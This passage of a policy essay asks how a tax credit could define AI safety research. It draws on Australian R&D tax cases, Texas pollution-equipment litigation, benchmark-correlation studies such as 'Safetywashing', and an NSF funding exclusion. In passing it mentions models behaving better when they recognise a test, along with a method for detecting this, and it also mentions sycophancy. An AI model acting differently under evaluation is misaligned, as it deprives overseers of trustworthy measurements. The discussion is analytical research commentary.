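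| Work associated with meeting legal requirements or standards, including routine testing | Not expressly |
| Reproducing a commercial product or process by examining it, or from plans or public information | No |
| Software for a company's own administration | Yes, it applies if that is the dominant purpose |

An excluded activity can still qualify as a supporting activity if it passes the dominant purpose test. For example, a consumer survey is never a core activity, but a company could claim for one it ran mainly to supply data for an experiment.

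The exclusion for meeting legal requirements would be useful in an AI safety credit, which could otherwise pay for tests that Congress already requires. The social science exclusion would be bad to copy because it could rule out research on whether chatbots manipulate their users.

In March 2026, the Australian government introduced a bill to exclude research related to tobacco and gambling from the incentive, except for work done for the "sole purpose" of harm minimisation. Newspapers had reported claims by gambling companies, including one of A$43 million by Tabcorp. A sole purpose test is easy to apply, since one document showing a commercial aim is enough to defeat a claim. It would also exclude most dual-use safety work. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which narrowly passes a dominant purpose test, would clearly fail.

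### A coal company's hypothesis

The Federal Court of Australia's *Coal of Queensland Pty Ltd v Innovation and Science Australia* (2021) shows how officials decide what a company's purpose was. The company had a permit to explore about 120 square kilometres of Queensland for coal. One formation's coal contained too much ash to mine profitably with established methods. In the year to June 2012, the company surveyed the area, drilled holes and paid specialists to test the samples. It claimed the offset on the grounds that it was trying to develop new ways of mining and cleaning the coal.

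To prove this, the company relied mainly on a hypothesis described by one of its directors, Cameron Vorias. He said that by the end of July 2011 he had recognised that new or improved methods might make such coal profitable. But he made that statement in 2017, when the dispute was already before a tribunal. The company had also described a hypothesis when it registered the work in April 2013, ten months after the year ended. In that version, existing methods had to improve before the coal could be profitable, which an experiment could hardly disprove.

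The board's expert, Andrew Vince, called Vorias's hypothesis "extraordinarily long, imprecise, ill-defined". He thought it stated the company's hopes and contained nothing testable, and he could find no research plan. The company's expert, Jeffrey Euston, replied that it was idealistic to expect a formal plan in industrial research. But he accepted that the surveys were part of exploring the deposit and that the specialists would probably have expected the disappointing test results.

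The tribunal concluded that the company had done ordinary exploration to learn the location, size and quality of the deposit. Three Federal Court judges dismissed the company's appeal. They agreed that the law does not require a research plan, but held that the tribunal could count the lack of one as evidence against the claim. They also held that officials can infer a company's purpose from the nature of the work and how predictable its results were.

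The company argued that nobody could have known the exact test results in advance. The board's lawyer offered the analogy of a routine cholesterol test, which is not an experiment just because the patient does not know what it will show, and the judges found this useful. Similarly, a laboratory that runs a standard safety benchmark on a new model does not know the score beforehand, but it may just be taking a routine measurement.

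The claim for core activities would have failed even with a genuine research purpose. The judges explained that the exclusion for mineral exploration applies even when a company is also seeking new knowledge.

One of the surveys used an airborne electromagnetic method that was untested on coal projects. The tribunal treated this test as a geophysics company's research project. For the coal company, the survey was exploration, because it used the results to decide where to drill. An AI laboratory could be in the coal company's position if it let a startup try a new interpretability tool on its chatbot and used the results only to fix bugs.

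### A planning document and a clean-up

The Federal Court of Australia's *Moreton Resources Limited v Innovation and Science Australia* (2019) concerns a company with a plan to burn coal underground and collect the gas, which it hoped eventually to use in a power station. Moreton built a pilot plant near Kingaroy in Queensland, but the plant broke down five days after ignition in March 2010 and contaminated groundwater. The state ordered it to stay shut and later banned the technique.

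Moreton claimed the offset for work from mid-2011 to mid-2014, much of it cleaning up and monitoring the site. The tribunal found that Moreton did much of this work to meet legal requirements, so it could not be a core activity. Moreton argued that it was at least a supporting activity for the original pilot. The tribunal rejected this too, because it thought the pilot was "testing the application of existing technology at a particular site and nothing more", so there was no core activity to support.

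The judges disagreed, because nothing in the definition stops a company from seeking new knowledge by finding out how an existing technology works at a new site. They also questioned the tribunal's view that Moreton had not been trying to show that the process could be environmentally friendly. A planning document from May 2008 gave safe and environmentally responsible operation as one of the pilot plant's purposes. Moreton wrote it almost two years before ignition and listed specific trials in it, including monitoring of groundwater and air quality, so it is much better evidence than a hypothesis written for a tribunal.

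Because the clean-up was on the list of exclusions, Moreton also had to show that the clean-up's dominant purpose was to support the pilot. The judges sent this question back to the tribunal. Moreton argued that the pilot's environmental permit required the clean-up, which made it part of the same project. But Moreton would have had to clean up the site even if it had no further interest in the results, which suggests that the clean-up's dominant purpose was to obey the law.

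### Claims that succeeded

Companies have also won disputes about purpose. In *Taxpayer wins in latest AAT R&D decision*, Bertram describes PKWK, a soil treatment company that investigated whether heating household waste without air could produce fuel and electricity. The company wanted to build a commercial plant, but the tribunal found that this aim could coexist with the purpose of generating new knowledge. The tribunal also accepted that learning what does not work is new knowledge.

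PKWK proved that it had a hypothesis through witnesses and a consultancy agreement signed in August 2014. The board suggested that the company had altered a 2013 diagram to make the work appear to date from 2015. PKWK's director pointed out differences between the earlier and later documents and produced other records from the time, and the tribunal accepted his account.

An earlier case concerned JLSP, which ran clinical trials under contract. The only dispute about its core activities was whether JLSP had the purpose of generating new knowledge. According to Swanson Reed, a firm of research tax advisers, the tribunal agreed with the board that the claimant itself must have this purpose, but found that JLSP did, even though it worked under contract. By the same reasoning, an outside organisation that tests a laboratory's models for a fee could have its own research purpose.

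### Records an AI laboratory would have

PwC's *"Dominant Purpose" test in the R&D Tax Incentive* advises companies to compare the commercial and research purposes of each supporting activity and to keep records made at the time. An AI laboratory would have plenty of records, but some would be much easier than others to write with a tax claim in mind:

| Record | What it could show | How easily a company could write it to fit the test |
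|---|---|---|
| Project plan and hypothesis | What the team expected to learn | Very easily |
| Approval of money or computing time | Who agreed to pay, and what they expected in return | Fairly easily, though managers also use it to choose between projects |
| Internal messages | The reasons staff gave each other | With difficulty, because many people write them |
| Experiment logs and code history | What the team ran and when | With difficulty, but they rarely show why |
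| Release decision | Which result persuaded the company to use the method | With difficulty, because the company needs an accurate measure |

A dated hypothesis is weaker evidence of purpose from an AI laboratory than from a coal company, because the laboratory could easily have its own language model draft a sensible, genuinely dated one before every training run. An examiner would learn more by checking whether the team changed its next experiment when a result contradicted the hypothesis, or carried on with the product schedule.

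Budget approvals are harder to fake because managers may be held to what they wrote. A manager who promises more subscribers to get A$10 million of computing time may later have to explain why they did not arrive. If the research director approved the same request because it might reveal deception, the company has better evidence of a safety aim. But once a credit depends on these forms, managers will learn to mention safety in them and to discuss subscribers only in person.

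Australian officials can also use the work itself as evidence of purpose. They are looking for a purpose of generating new knowledge, and routine work with predictable results is good evidence that a company had no such purpose. A safety purpose would often be harder to infer this way. A team studying deception and a team trying to attract subscribers could both be seeking new knowledge, so examiners of a safety credit would have to rely more on the company's written records.

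### Disputes and the plan to drop the test

Few disputes reach the tribunal. Swanson Reed's *2025 Annual Report for IISA* (2025) records two new applications in 2024–25, for an incentive that costs about A$4.3 billion a year (Sinclair, *RDTI or not RDTI*, 2026). The low number does not prove that the rules are clear, since a company may abandon a good claim if defending it would cost more than the offset.

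Disputes can also last for years. The judges ruled on Coal of Queensland's claim almost nine years after the end of the year it covered. In September 2025, after rehearing the case, the tribunal rejected a software company's claims for the financial years 2014 to 2016, according to Swanson Reed's *ART decision (Ultimate Vision Inventions Pty Ltd) finds R&D Activities not eligible* (2025). Few AI laboratories would still have the same staff to explain an experiment nine years later.

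Small companies find the demand for records especially difficult. In January 2025 the tribunal rejected a claim by Body by Michael because the company had combined existing processes and the outcome was already known. But PwC reports that the tribunal also criticised the board for onerous documentation requirements that were not in the legislation.

The government now wants to stop paying for supporting activities, which make up just under a third of claims. Companies would instead get a higher rate on core activities, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Tax Reform* (2026). The rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points. The government expects the changes to simplify the incentive and target it better (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and intends them to apply from July 2028. In late November 2026, the Senate sent a bill containing changes to the incentive to a committee inquiry, according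 to Tse's *Innovative business and R&D tax incentives bill pushed back for inquiry* (2026).

Removing supporting activities would end most arguments about dominant purpose, but it would make the definition of core activities more important. Companies currently get the same rate for both. Under the new rules, a large company now receiving the 16.5-point premium would gain A$210,000 by persuading officials that A$1 million of supporting work was part of an experiment. The AI laboratory with the A$10 million training run would have the same reason to call the whole run an experiment, and officials could not reject the claim merely because the laboratory also wanted to sell a chatbot.

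## Texas pollution-control property and its statutory list

Australian officials can reject a claim because of why a company did the work. Texas officials tried to reject claims on similar grounds for a machine that the state legislature had already listed as pollution-control equipment, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. The machine both cuts pollution and earns money, much as RLHF made chatbots safer in some ways and far easier to sell.

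A simple gas-fired power plant burns gas in a turbine and releases the hot exhaust, which contains nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. A heat recovery steam generator uses some of the exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Adair (2019), in *Advice Regarding Future Heat Recovery Steam Generator Applications*, averaged figures from an industry handbook and found that the gas turbines produced 318 megawatts and the steam turbines added 157. The plant gets about 50 percent more electricity from the same gas, so it emits about a third less pollution per unit of electricity even if its exhaust is no cleaner. An engineer cannot separate the extra electricity from the pollution reduction, because both come from the same steam.

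### The exemption and the list

Texas counties, cities and school districts tax property every year according to its value. In 1993 voters let the legislature exempt pollution-control property from these taxes, and section 11.31 of the Texas Tax Code contains the rules. To qualify, equipment must control pollution "wholly or partly", and the owner must have used, built, bought or installed it at least partly to meet or exceed an environmental regulation.

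The second condition is a purpose test, but the word "partly" makes it much easier to pass than Australia's dominant purpose test. A power company that mainly wanted more electricity could still qualify. In 2001 the state's Attorney General concluded that production equipment designed to limit pollution could earn the exemption, but only for the portion that controls pollution, according to Ezel's *Does Texas' pollution-control property tax exemption cover equipment at a brand-new facility?*

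The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) decides whether equipment qualifies and what share of its value is exempt. In 2007 the legislature limited that power by adding a list of 18 entries, all of which TCEQ had to adopt, though it could add others. The eighth entry is heat recovery steam generators.

| | Unlisted equipment | Listed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Must the owner describe the environmental benefits? | Yes | No |
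| What does TCEQ decide? | Whether the equipment controls pollution, and what share is exempt | Only what share is exempt |
| How long does TCEQ have? | Up to a year, including a first appeal | 30 days |

Most entries on the list name a machine or a process, but the last covers "any other equipment designed to prevent, capture, abate, or monitor" nitrogen oxides and certain other pollutants. That wording describes a purpose, so an official has to judge what a machine is for before knowing whether it is on the list.

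TCEQ must update the list at least once every three years, but it may remove an item only if it finds "compelling evidence" that the item has no pollution-control benefits. This test does not consider whether owners would buy the equipment without an exemption. A similar rule would probably keep RLHF on an AI safety list indefinitely, because an official would struggle to show that the method has no safety benefit, even if many companies now use it for commercial reasons.

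### "Used solely for production"

TCEQ at first let owners of listed equipment propose their own method for calculating the exempt share. Many received 100% exemptions, which are hard to defend for equipment that generates electricity, and several county appraisers appealed. In 2009 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3206* required TCEQ to apply the same standards to listed and unlisted equipment. In response, TCEQ used its existing formula for all dual-use equipment. The formula takes the equipment's total cost and subtracts the cost of comparable equipment without pollution control and the value of what the equipment produces.

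According to the Texas Supreme Court's *Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality* (2019), Brazos Electric applied in April 2009 for a full exemption for the generator at its Johnson County plant, and TCEQ put the application on hold. In March 2012 the cooperative applied again, for exemptions of about 61% at Johnson County and 75% at a second plant in Jack County. It cited the environmental regulations that it had installed the generators to meet or exceed. That July, TCEQ's executive director rejected both applications on the grounds that such generators "are used solely for production".

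TCEQ had previously taken the opposite view. In 2008 it found that three other owners' equipment was pollution-control property, according to Locke Lord, a law firm that represented them. The Texas Court of Appeals in El Paso later observed that the two sides mostly agreed on the science, so the disagreement wasn't about engineering.

The commissioners who run TCEQ set aside the director's decisions and asked for new ones. The director then applied the formula, calculated pollution-control shares of −82.55% and −277.5%, and rejected both applications again.

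The main disagreement was about what the cooperative would have installed instead. The director assumed a new boiler producing the same amount of steam, while Brazos Electric assumed $150,000 of pipe to carry the exhaust away. The pipe would have been enough for an owner content with the gas turbine alone, but not for one who wanted steam. TCEQ faced the but-for test here, and as with InstructGPT, the answer depended on what counted as "the work."

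### The ruling

Brazos Electric sued and lost in the trial court. Two appeals courts then disagreed. In July 2017 the Austin court ruled for eight other owners, and soon afterwards the El Paso court ruled against Brazos Electric. Justice Palafox of the El Paso court dissented, arguing that denying even a partial exemption contradicted the text of the law (Texas Court of Appeals, 2017).

On May 3, 2019, the Texas Supreme Court reached the same conclusion. Justice Debra Lehrmann's opinion depends largely on the difference between "if" and "that". The director must "determine if" ordinary equipment controls pollution, but must "determine that" listed equipment does. The legislature had already decided that listed equipment controls pollution, so the director could only set the share that qualified.

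That share had to be more than zero because, as Lehrmann put it, "partly" cannot mean "in no part". It also had to be less than 100%, since nobody seemed to dispute that some of a generator's value came from producing electricity.

Gravel2Gavel's *A Property Tax Exemption, Misapplied, in Texas*, a post on a law firm's blog, describes the decision as unanimous. On the same day, the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the eight other owners in *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality v. Brazos Valley Energy, LLC* (2019), in which one justice did not take part.

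TCEQ had argued that it still needed to examine each application, because the state constitution allows the exemption only for property meant at least partly to meet environmental regulations. Lehrmann replied that the legislature had determined that listed equipment necessarily meets this condition. TCEQ could remove an item from the list if it had compelling evidence against the item, but it had never tried to remove the generators.

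The agency also asked what would stop an eccentric billionaire from burying a generator in the desert as a work of art and claiming the exemption. Lehrmann answered that applicants must still state the purpose of the installation, so the billionaire would essentially have to lie. Even with the list, therefore, TCEQ could use purpose to reject an absurd claim, but not to deny all relief to an ordinary power plant.

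### How much of a generator is exempt?

The generators qualified because they were on the list, but the ruling guaranteed their owners only an exemption above zero. The court expressed no opinion on whether TCEQ's formula was sound, so most of the money was still in dispute. Suppose a generator is worth $100 million in a place where local property taxes total 2% a year. A 65% exemption would save the owner $1.3 million a year, while a 1% exemption would save $20,000.

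In July 2019, TCEQ asked its advisory committee how to set the share for future applications and whether to take the generators off the list. Adair, who chaired the committee, reported that the members voted 12–0 against removal because they agreed that the generators help the environment. They then voted 7–6 for a fixed share of 65%, after rejecting 47% by the same margin.

Six of the seven members who supported 65% represented industry, and the seventh was an independent technical expert. Their opponents included a school superintendent, a retired county appraiser, and representatives of city and county organisations and the environmental group Sierra Club. The vote mostly split between those who would gain the tax money and those who would lose it, which is a reason to be careful about letting a committee of AI companies and their critics set a credit's terms.

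TCEQ changed its rules on the generators in December 2020, according to its history of the programme, *Tax Relief for Property Used for Environmental Protection*. TCEQ's *Tier I Table* (2026), the current list of equipment with preset shares, sets the generators' share at 65%. The table normally excludes equipment that yields something to sell, so TCEQ had to write an exception for them. A company planning a new plant can now look up the figure before it builds. Brazos Electric waited ten years to learn only that its share could not be zero, although the law gave TCEQ 30 days to decide.

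### Was this the right result?

The decision is hard to fault as a reading of the statute. Texas courts normally resolve doubts about a tax exemption against the person claiming it, but "shall determine that" leaves little room for doubt. The legislature knew that the generators made electricity and listed them anyway. If officials could overrule that choice by finding that the equipment was for production, the list would protect only equipment whose purpose nobody disputed.

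The owners also had a fair complaint about consistency. An incentive works poorly if an agency approves a type of equipment in 2008 and rejects it in 2012 even though its function has not changed. A laboratory's research director would have the same problem if the IRS accepted interpretability research one year and later classified it as product development.

The case against the result is mainly about money. Daryl Attaway, a committee member who voted for the lower share, understood the programme as relief for the extra money companies spend to meet environmental rules. The minutes, TCEQ's *Tax Relief for Pollution Control Property Advisory Committee* (2019), record that he asked what extra money companies are spending if they now build only plants with these generators. Cyrus Reed of the Sierra Club replied that developers could still choose simpler gas plants. Mike Nasi, who represented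 a clean coal foundation, added that financial risk was keeping companies from building the more efficient kind.

If Nasi was right, the exemption may persuade some companies to build cleaner plants. But section 11.31 does not require an owner to show that the exemption influenced its decision, and an owner who would have installed the generator anyway saves just as much tax.

TCEQ's constitutional argument also deserves a better answer than it got. A legislature can find that a type of machine reduces pollution, but it cannot know why each future owner will buy one. This probably matters little in practice for gas plants, because they have to meet emissions limits and most owners could truthfully give that as part of their purpose. It would matter more for AI safety, because many companies that use human feedback have no safety rule to meet and may only want a more popular chatbot.

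The list may also have covered more than its drafters intended. It came from a bill on advanced clean energy projects, but the Attorney General concluded in December 2007 that its wording was not limited to them, according to Ezel's *TX GA-0587 December 20, 2007*. An AI safety list that named "interpretability" could likewise cover more than its drafters intended.

A machine that is cleaner per unit of electricity can still do harm if companies run it more. Reed worried that the more efficient plants might increase total emissions for this reason, though Nasi said the data did not show an increase. Critics of RLHF make a similar argument about the race that followed ChatGPT.

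The committee also discussed whether a solar farm that replaced a polluting plant would qualify. Reed thought it would not, because a solar farm has no emissions and so no emissions limit to meet. The exemption therefore rewards a company for making a gas plant cleaner but not for replacing it with a solar farm. A list of methods for making powerful models safer would have the same bias, since a company that solved its problem with a simpler, less dangerous system would have nothing to claim.

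Most of these objections are to the statute itself, and the court could not have fixed them without ignoring it. The removal rule is the part most worth changing in an AI safety credit. Don Lee, the committee member from an organisation of urban counties, suggested treating the generators as having no environmental benefit if applications consistently showed that they cost less than the technology they replaced. He did not think this was true of them. His suggestion fits the Texas wording badly, because a cheaper machine can still reduce pollution, but it comes much closer to testing whether companies need the subsidy.

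In January 2026 TCEQ dropped the three-year review of the table that contains the 65% figure, calling the review an unnecessary burden, according to its *Tax Relief for Property Used for Environmental Protection* (2026). It also dropped the requirement for compelling evidence before adding or removing items. It kept the review for the legislature's list because the statute requires it. TCEQ could therefore lower the generators' 65% through an ordinary rule change, as long as the new figure was above zero.

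## Defining safety work by its measured effect

If officials could measure how much a research project improves AI safety, they would not need to ask why a laboratory did the work or look for its method on a list. That makes the idea attractive, but the measurement might go no better than a similar attempt in Texas, where officials got negative percentages when they tried to calculate what share of a generator controlled pollution.

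The effect of safety work is hard to measure because AI models tend to get better at many things at once. Suppose a laboratory's new model scores 70 on a safety test and its previous model scored 60. If other models with the same general ability as the new model score about 68, then eight of the ten points probably came from the extra ability, which the laboratory was going to pursue anyway. An effect-based definition would count only the other two points, a kind of gain that researchers call differential safety progress.

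*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety tests follow general ability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

### Building a capabilities score

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which kept tests with more widely spread scores from dominating.

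They then combined the 12 results into one number per model. A simple average would give every test the same weight. The researchers instead used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most:

Capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

*B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each test. PC₁, the first principal component, is the list of weights. The formula multiplies each of a model's results by that test's weight and adds up the products. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

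Next, the researchers ranked the same models on each safety test, with the safest first, and compared this ranking with the ranking by capabilities score. They used the Spearman correlation, which without ties is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, *ρ* is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A correlation near zero means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe.

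Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of the researchers' own capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

### Which safety tests follow capability

About half of the safety tests had a high correlation with capabilities. These are some of the results for chat models:

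| Area | Test | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench, conversations graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena, public votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA and QuALITY, difficult questions | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
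| Bias | CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval | 28.5% and 33.2% |
| Resisting attacks | Three kinds of jailbreak, which try to bypass a model's refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Weapons | Knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

On the weapons test, models score as safer if they have less knowledge that could help an attacker, so the negative correlation with capability means that more capable models had more of this knowledge.

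A test's name was a poor guide to its result. For example, two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, differed widely in their correlation with accuracy on a knowledge test. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

If a model is right a share *p* of the time and always states a confidence of *c*, its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The first term measures calibration, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence is underconfident but scores better, at 0.10. A company that uses the Brier score to measure calibration could therefore improve its result by building a model that is more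 accurate but worse at judging its own confidence.

### Preference scores and RLHF

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, though MT-Bench uses a language model as the judge instead of people. RLHF also trains models to give answers people like. Both tests' correlations with general capabilities are well above the 40% line, and each test's correlation with training computation is nearly the same as its correlation with capabilities (79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena). A company could probably raise either score by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies can improve on such tests without making anything safer.

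The correlation does not show that RLHF is just capability research, because it compares finished models. It suggests that people like more capable models, but not how much human feedback added to any of them. InstructGPT suggests that feedback can add a lot, since raters preferred its smallest version to a model more than a hundred times its size. If officials measured safety by preference scores, most of that gain would count as improvement beyond general ability, and they would pay generously for routine chatbot tuning. Someone therefore has to decide whether a score measures safety before subtracting the effect of capability.

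The sycophancy result is more useful for separating RLHF projects. Flattery got worse as models became more capable, so a team that trained a model to flatter less would be working against the trend, unlike a team that only made its chatbot more popular.

### Later studies

Later researchers have found much the same pattern in models newer than the 2024 ones. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in a recent set of results from frontier models.

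*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

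The two studies seem to disagree about bias, where Ren and colleagues found mostly low correlations. Scoring may explain some of the difference. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is nevertheless often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

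They also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever the tests were meant to measure. A company might therefore be able to lower a test's correlation with capability by changing how it grades the test.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single underlying "safety" ability in the results of eight safety tests and did not find one. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a credit for higher refusal scores would partly pay companies to make their chatbots less useful.

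General ability also has more than one component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis that found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness". Models with this pattern are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often are. Such a model's capabilities score would depend on how many coding tests an agency included.

Even so, models of similar ability can differ greatly in safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large had similar scores on a hard science test, 47% and 44%. On a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest, Nova Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral Large 0.24. Some of that gap could reflect incompetence, because the test counts a failed attempt at harm as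 safe. But a difference this large suggests that a safety credit could reward something besides general ability.

### The correlation as a tax rule

A tax authority could best use the correlation as a rough but-for test for a whole topic. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, companies will probably deliver it without a subsidy. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. A credit could therefore cover only topics whose test scores correlate weakly with capability.

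The eligible topics would change over time. In a post about their paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers say that TruthfulQA scores tracked scale less closely among weaker models than they do now. A commenter added that if companies start removing weapons knowledge from every new model, a test of that knowledge could become positively correlated with capability. That would be a sensible time to stop subsidizing the removal, because it would have become routine.

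But a low correlation does not mean that companies neglect a topic. A bank wants a chatbot that resists jailbreaks, so its supplier has a commercial reason to work on jailbreak resistance, even if it has little to do with general ability.

#### One project's effect

The correlation also cannot show what any particular project achieved. The same commenter pointed out that newer models are more capable and have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and capability tests are included.

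A laboratory could measure a project's effect by training the same model twice, with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to make such comparisons the norm, but that others easily ignore them. A tax authority could enforce the norm. However, if each training run costs $10 million, the laboratory would spend $20 million on the two runs, and a 25% credit would pay back only $5 million. The laboratory could instead compare models that cost $200,000 to train, but the method may work differently on a large model.

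It is easier to base eligibility on measured effect when the subsidy rewards a finished product. Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10% for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, with certification requirements that officials would update once or twice a year. The certifier would need to know whether the system was safe, but not which project made it safe. A research credit, by contrast, has to pay for projects, including good ones that fail.

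#### Bad tests with good correlations

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a test is good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and would easily stay under the 40% threshold.

Wang and colleagues found a weak measure in R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

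The opposite error, excluding real safety work, would hurt research on supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers in this field often use GPQA and QuALITY. Scores on both correlate highly with capability, so the tests mostly measure capability. Better supervision may still be useful. Ren and colleagues are right that a higher GPQA score is poor evidence of progress on safety, but a tax rule based on that score could exclude the whole field, including work that companies have little other reason to fund.

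#### Research without a score

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the detection of unusual behaviour, and trojans (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) because these areas had no well-established tests. Under a strict effect-based definition, neither this work nor theory would earn a credit, though the researchers acknowledge that early conceptual work produced the useful idea of corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction from people.

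A legislature could exempt research from the measurement requirement if no test of its effect exists, but laboratories would then have a reason not to develop one. The exemption would also need its own definition of safety research, based on either purpose or a list of activities.

#### Choosing the result

A company that could choose its own evidence would rarely fail to qualify. Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge answers from 20 models in two ways and measured how each score correlated with a broad knowledge test. The correlation was 71% when they gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but 16% when they counted only the safe ones. A company that wanted a correlation below 40% would report the second figure.

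The choice of models matters as much. The 16% figure was 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models. They also compared two safety tests whose results were unrelated across 18 models. When they drew seven of those models at random, a quarter of the draws showed a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

Even an honest measurement would be too imprecise for a sharp cut-off. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% measured across 26 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 70%. One of the 2024 tests of resistance to altered text had a correlation of 45.8%, and Discrim-Eval, a bias test, had 33.2%. The first would fail and the second would pass, but the difference could easily be chance.

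An agency could choose the tests, measures and models itself, but laboratories would then train their models to do well on those tests. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be unusually cautious on some questions, then looked for improbable patterns of answers. They caught at least 80% of these cases, with a threshold that would also flag one honest model in ten.

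### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

The National Science Foundation has used a simpler rule that requires no correlation. In February 2023 it invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $20 million research programme run with the private funders Open Philanthropy, which contributed $5 million, and Good Ventures. Universities and nonprofit organisations could apply, but companies could not.

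The call excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries and proposals that did not focus on safety.

An online announcement, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, described the first exclusion as ruling out research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning large side effects on what AI can do. The exclusion's wording is narrower, because it concerns how a project improves safety, not what else the project might lead to. For example, Anthropic's research on induction heads would probably have been eligible because any safety benefit came from understanding models, even though other researchers used the research to design faster models.

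Little is public about how reviewers applied the exclusion. NSF sends proposals to a programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts, and it keeps their reviews confidential. The review criteria in the call did not repeat the exclusion. The best remaining evidence is the list of 11 projects, worth $10.9 million, that NSF announced after the first round.

Most of these projects would build monitors, stress tests or mathematical guarantees for systems such as robots, self-driving cars and power grids. None aims only to build a more accurate model. This fits the exclusion, but the list does not include rejected proposals, so it cannot show whether the rule kept any out.

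The list suggests that reviewers accepted dual-use work. A University of Virginia project would search for rare situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring. A car company would want that too, but the project fits the NSF wording because it improves safety by fixing dangerous failures rather than by raising average driving performance.

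Researchers from the programme met others in the field at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), still listed how to suitably define safety for a given application as one of the key questions. NSF could fund the work without a general answer because each applicant had to supply its own definition.

### Adding the exclusion to a credit

A legislature could add a similar sentence to either kind of definition:

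> An invented example reads, "Research does not qualify if it would reduce risk mainly by improving the system's general performance."

Adding an exclusion for safety gains that track general capability to a purpose-based definition would deal with sincere claimants whose work needs no subsidy. Suppose a laboratory truthfully says that it is training a larger model because larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. It passes a test of declared purpose, and its internal messages may support its stated reason. The exclusion lets an examiner reject the claim without questioning the laboratory's honesty, using evidence such as TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capability.

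The exclusion works less well with a list of eligible activities. If the list included "learning from human feedback", a team trying to earn more Love reactions could argue that the exclusion did not apply because its work did not reduce risk at all. NSF avoided this gap by separately requiring proposals to focus on safety. A list would need the same requirement, which would bring back a form of purpose test.

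Some projects would still be hard to classify under either definition. InstructGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, and experts could disagree about whether that came from better general performance. It also did worse on some standard tests, and under the NSF wording OpenAI could have cited this loss, known as the alignment tax, as evidence that the work qualified. A company could accept a small loss on such tests to make its product work look like safety research.

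People would argue over the word "mainly", much as they have over "dominant" in Australia, but the evidence would be different because experts would examine how a method works, which a company cannot change by rewriting a project plan. With 60 projects a year and three reviewers for each, an agency would need 180 reviews a year. That is manageable, though many of the best-qualified reviewers work for competing laboratories.

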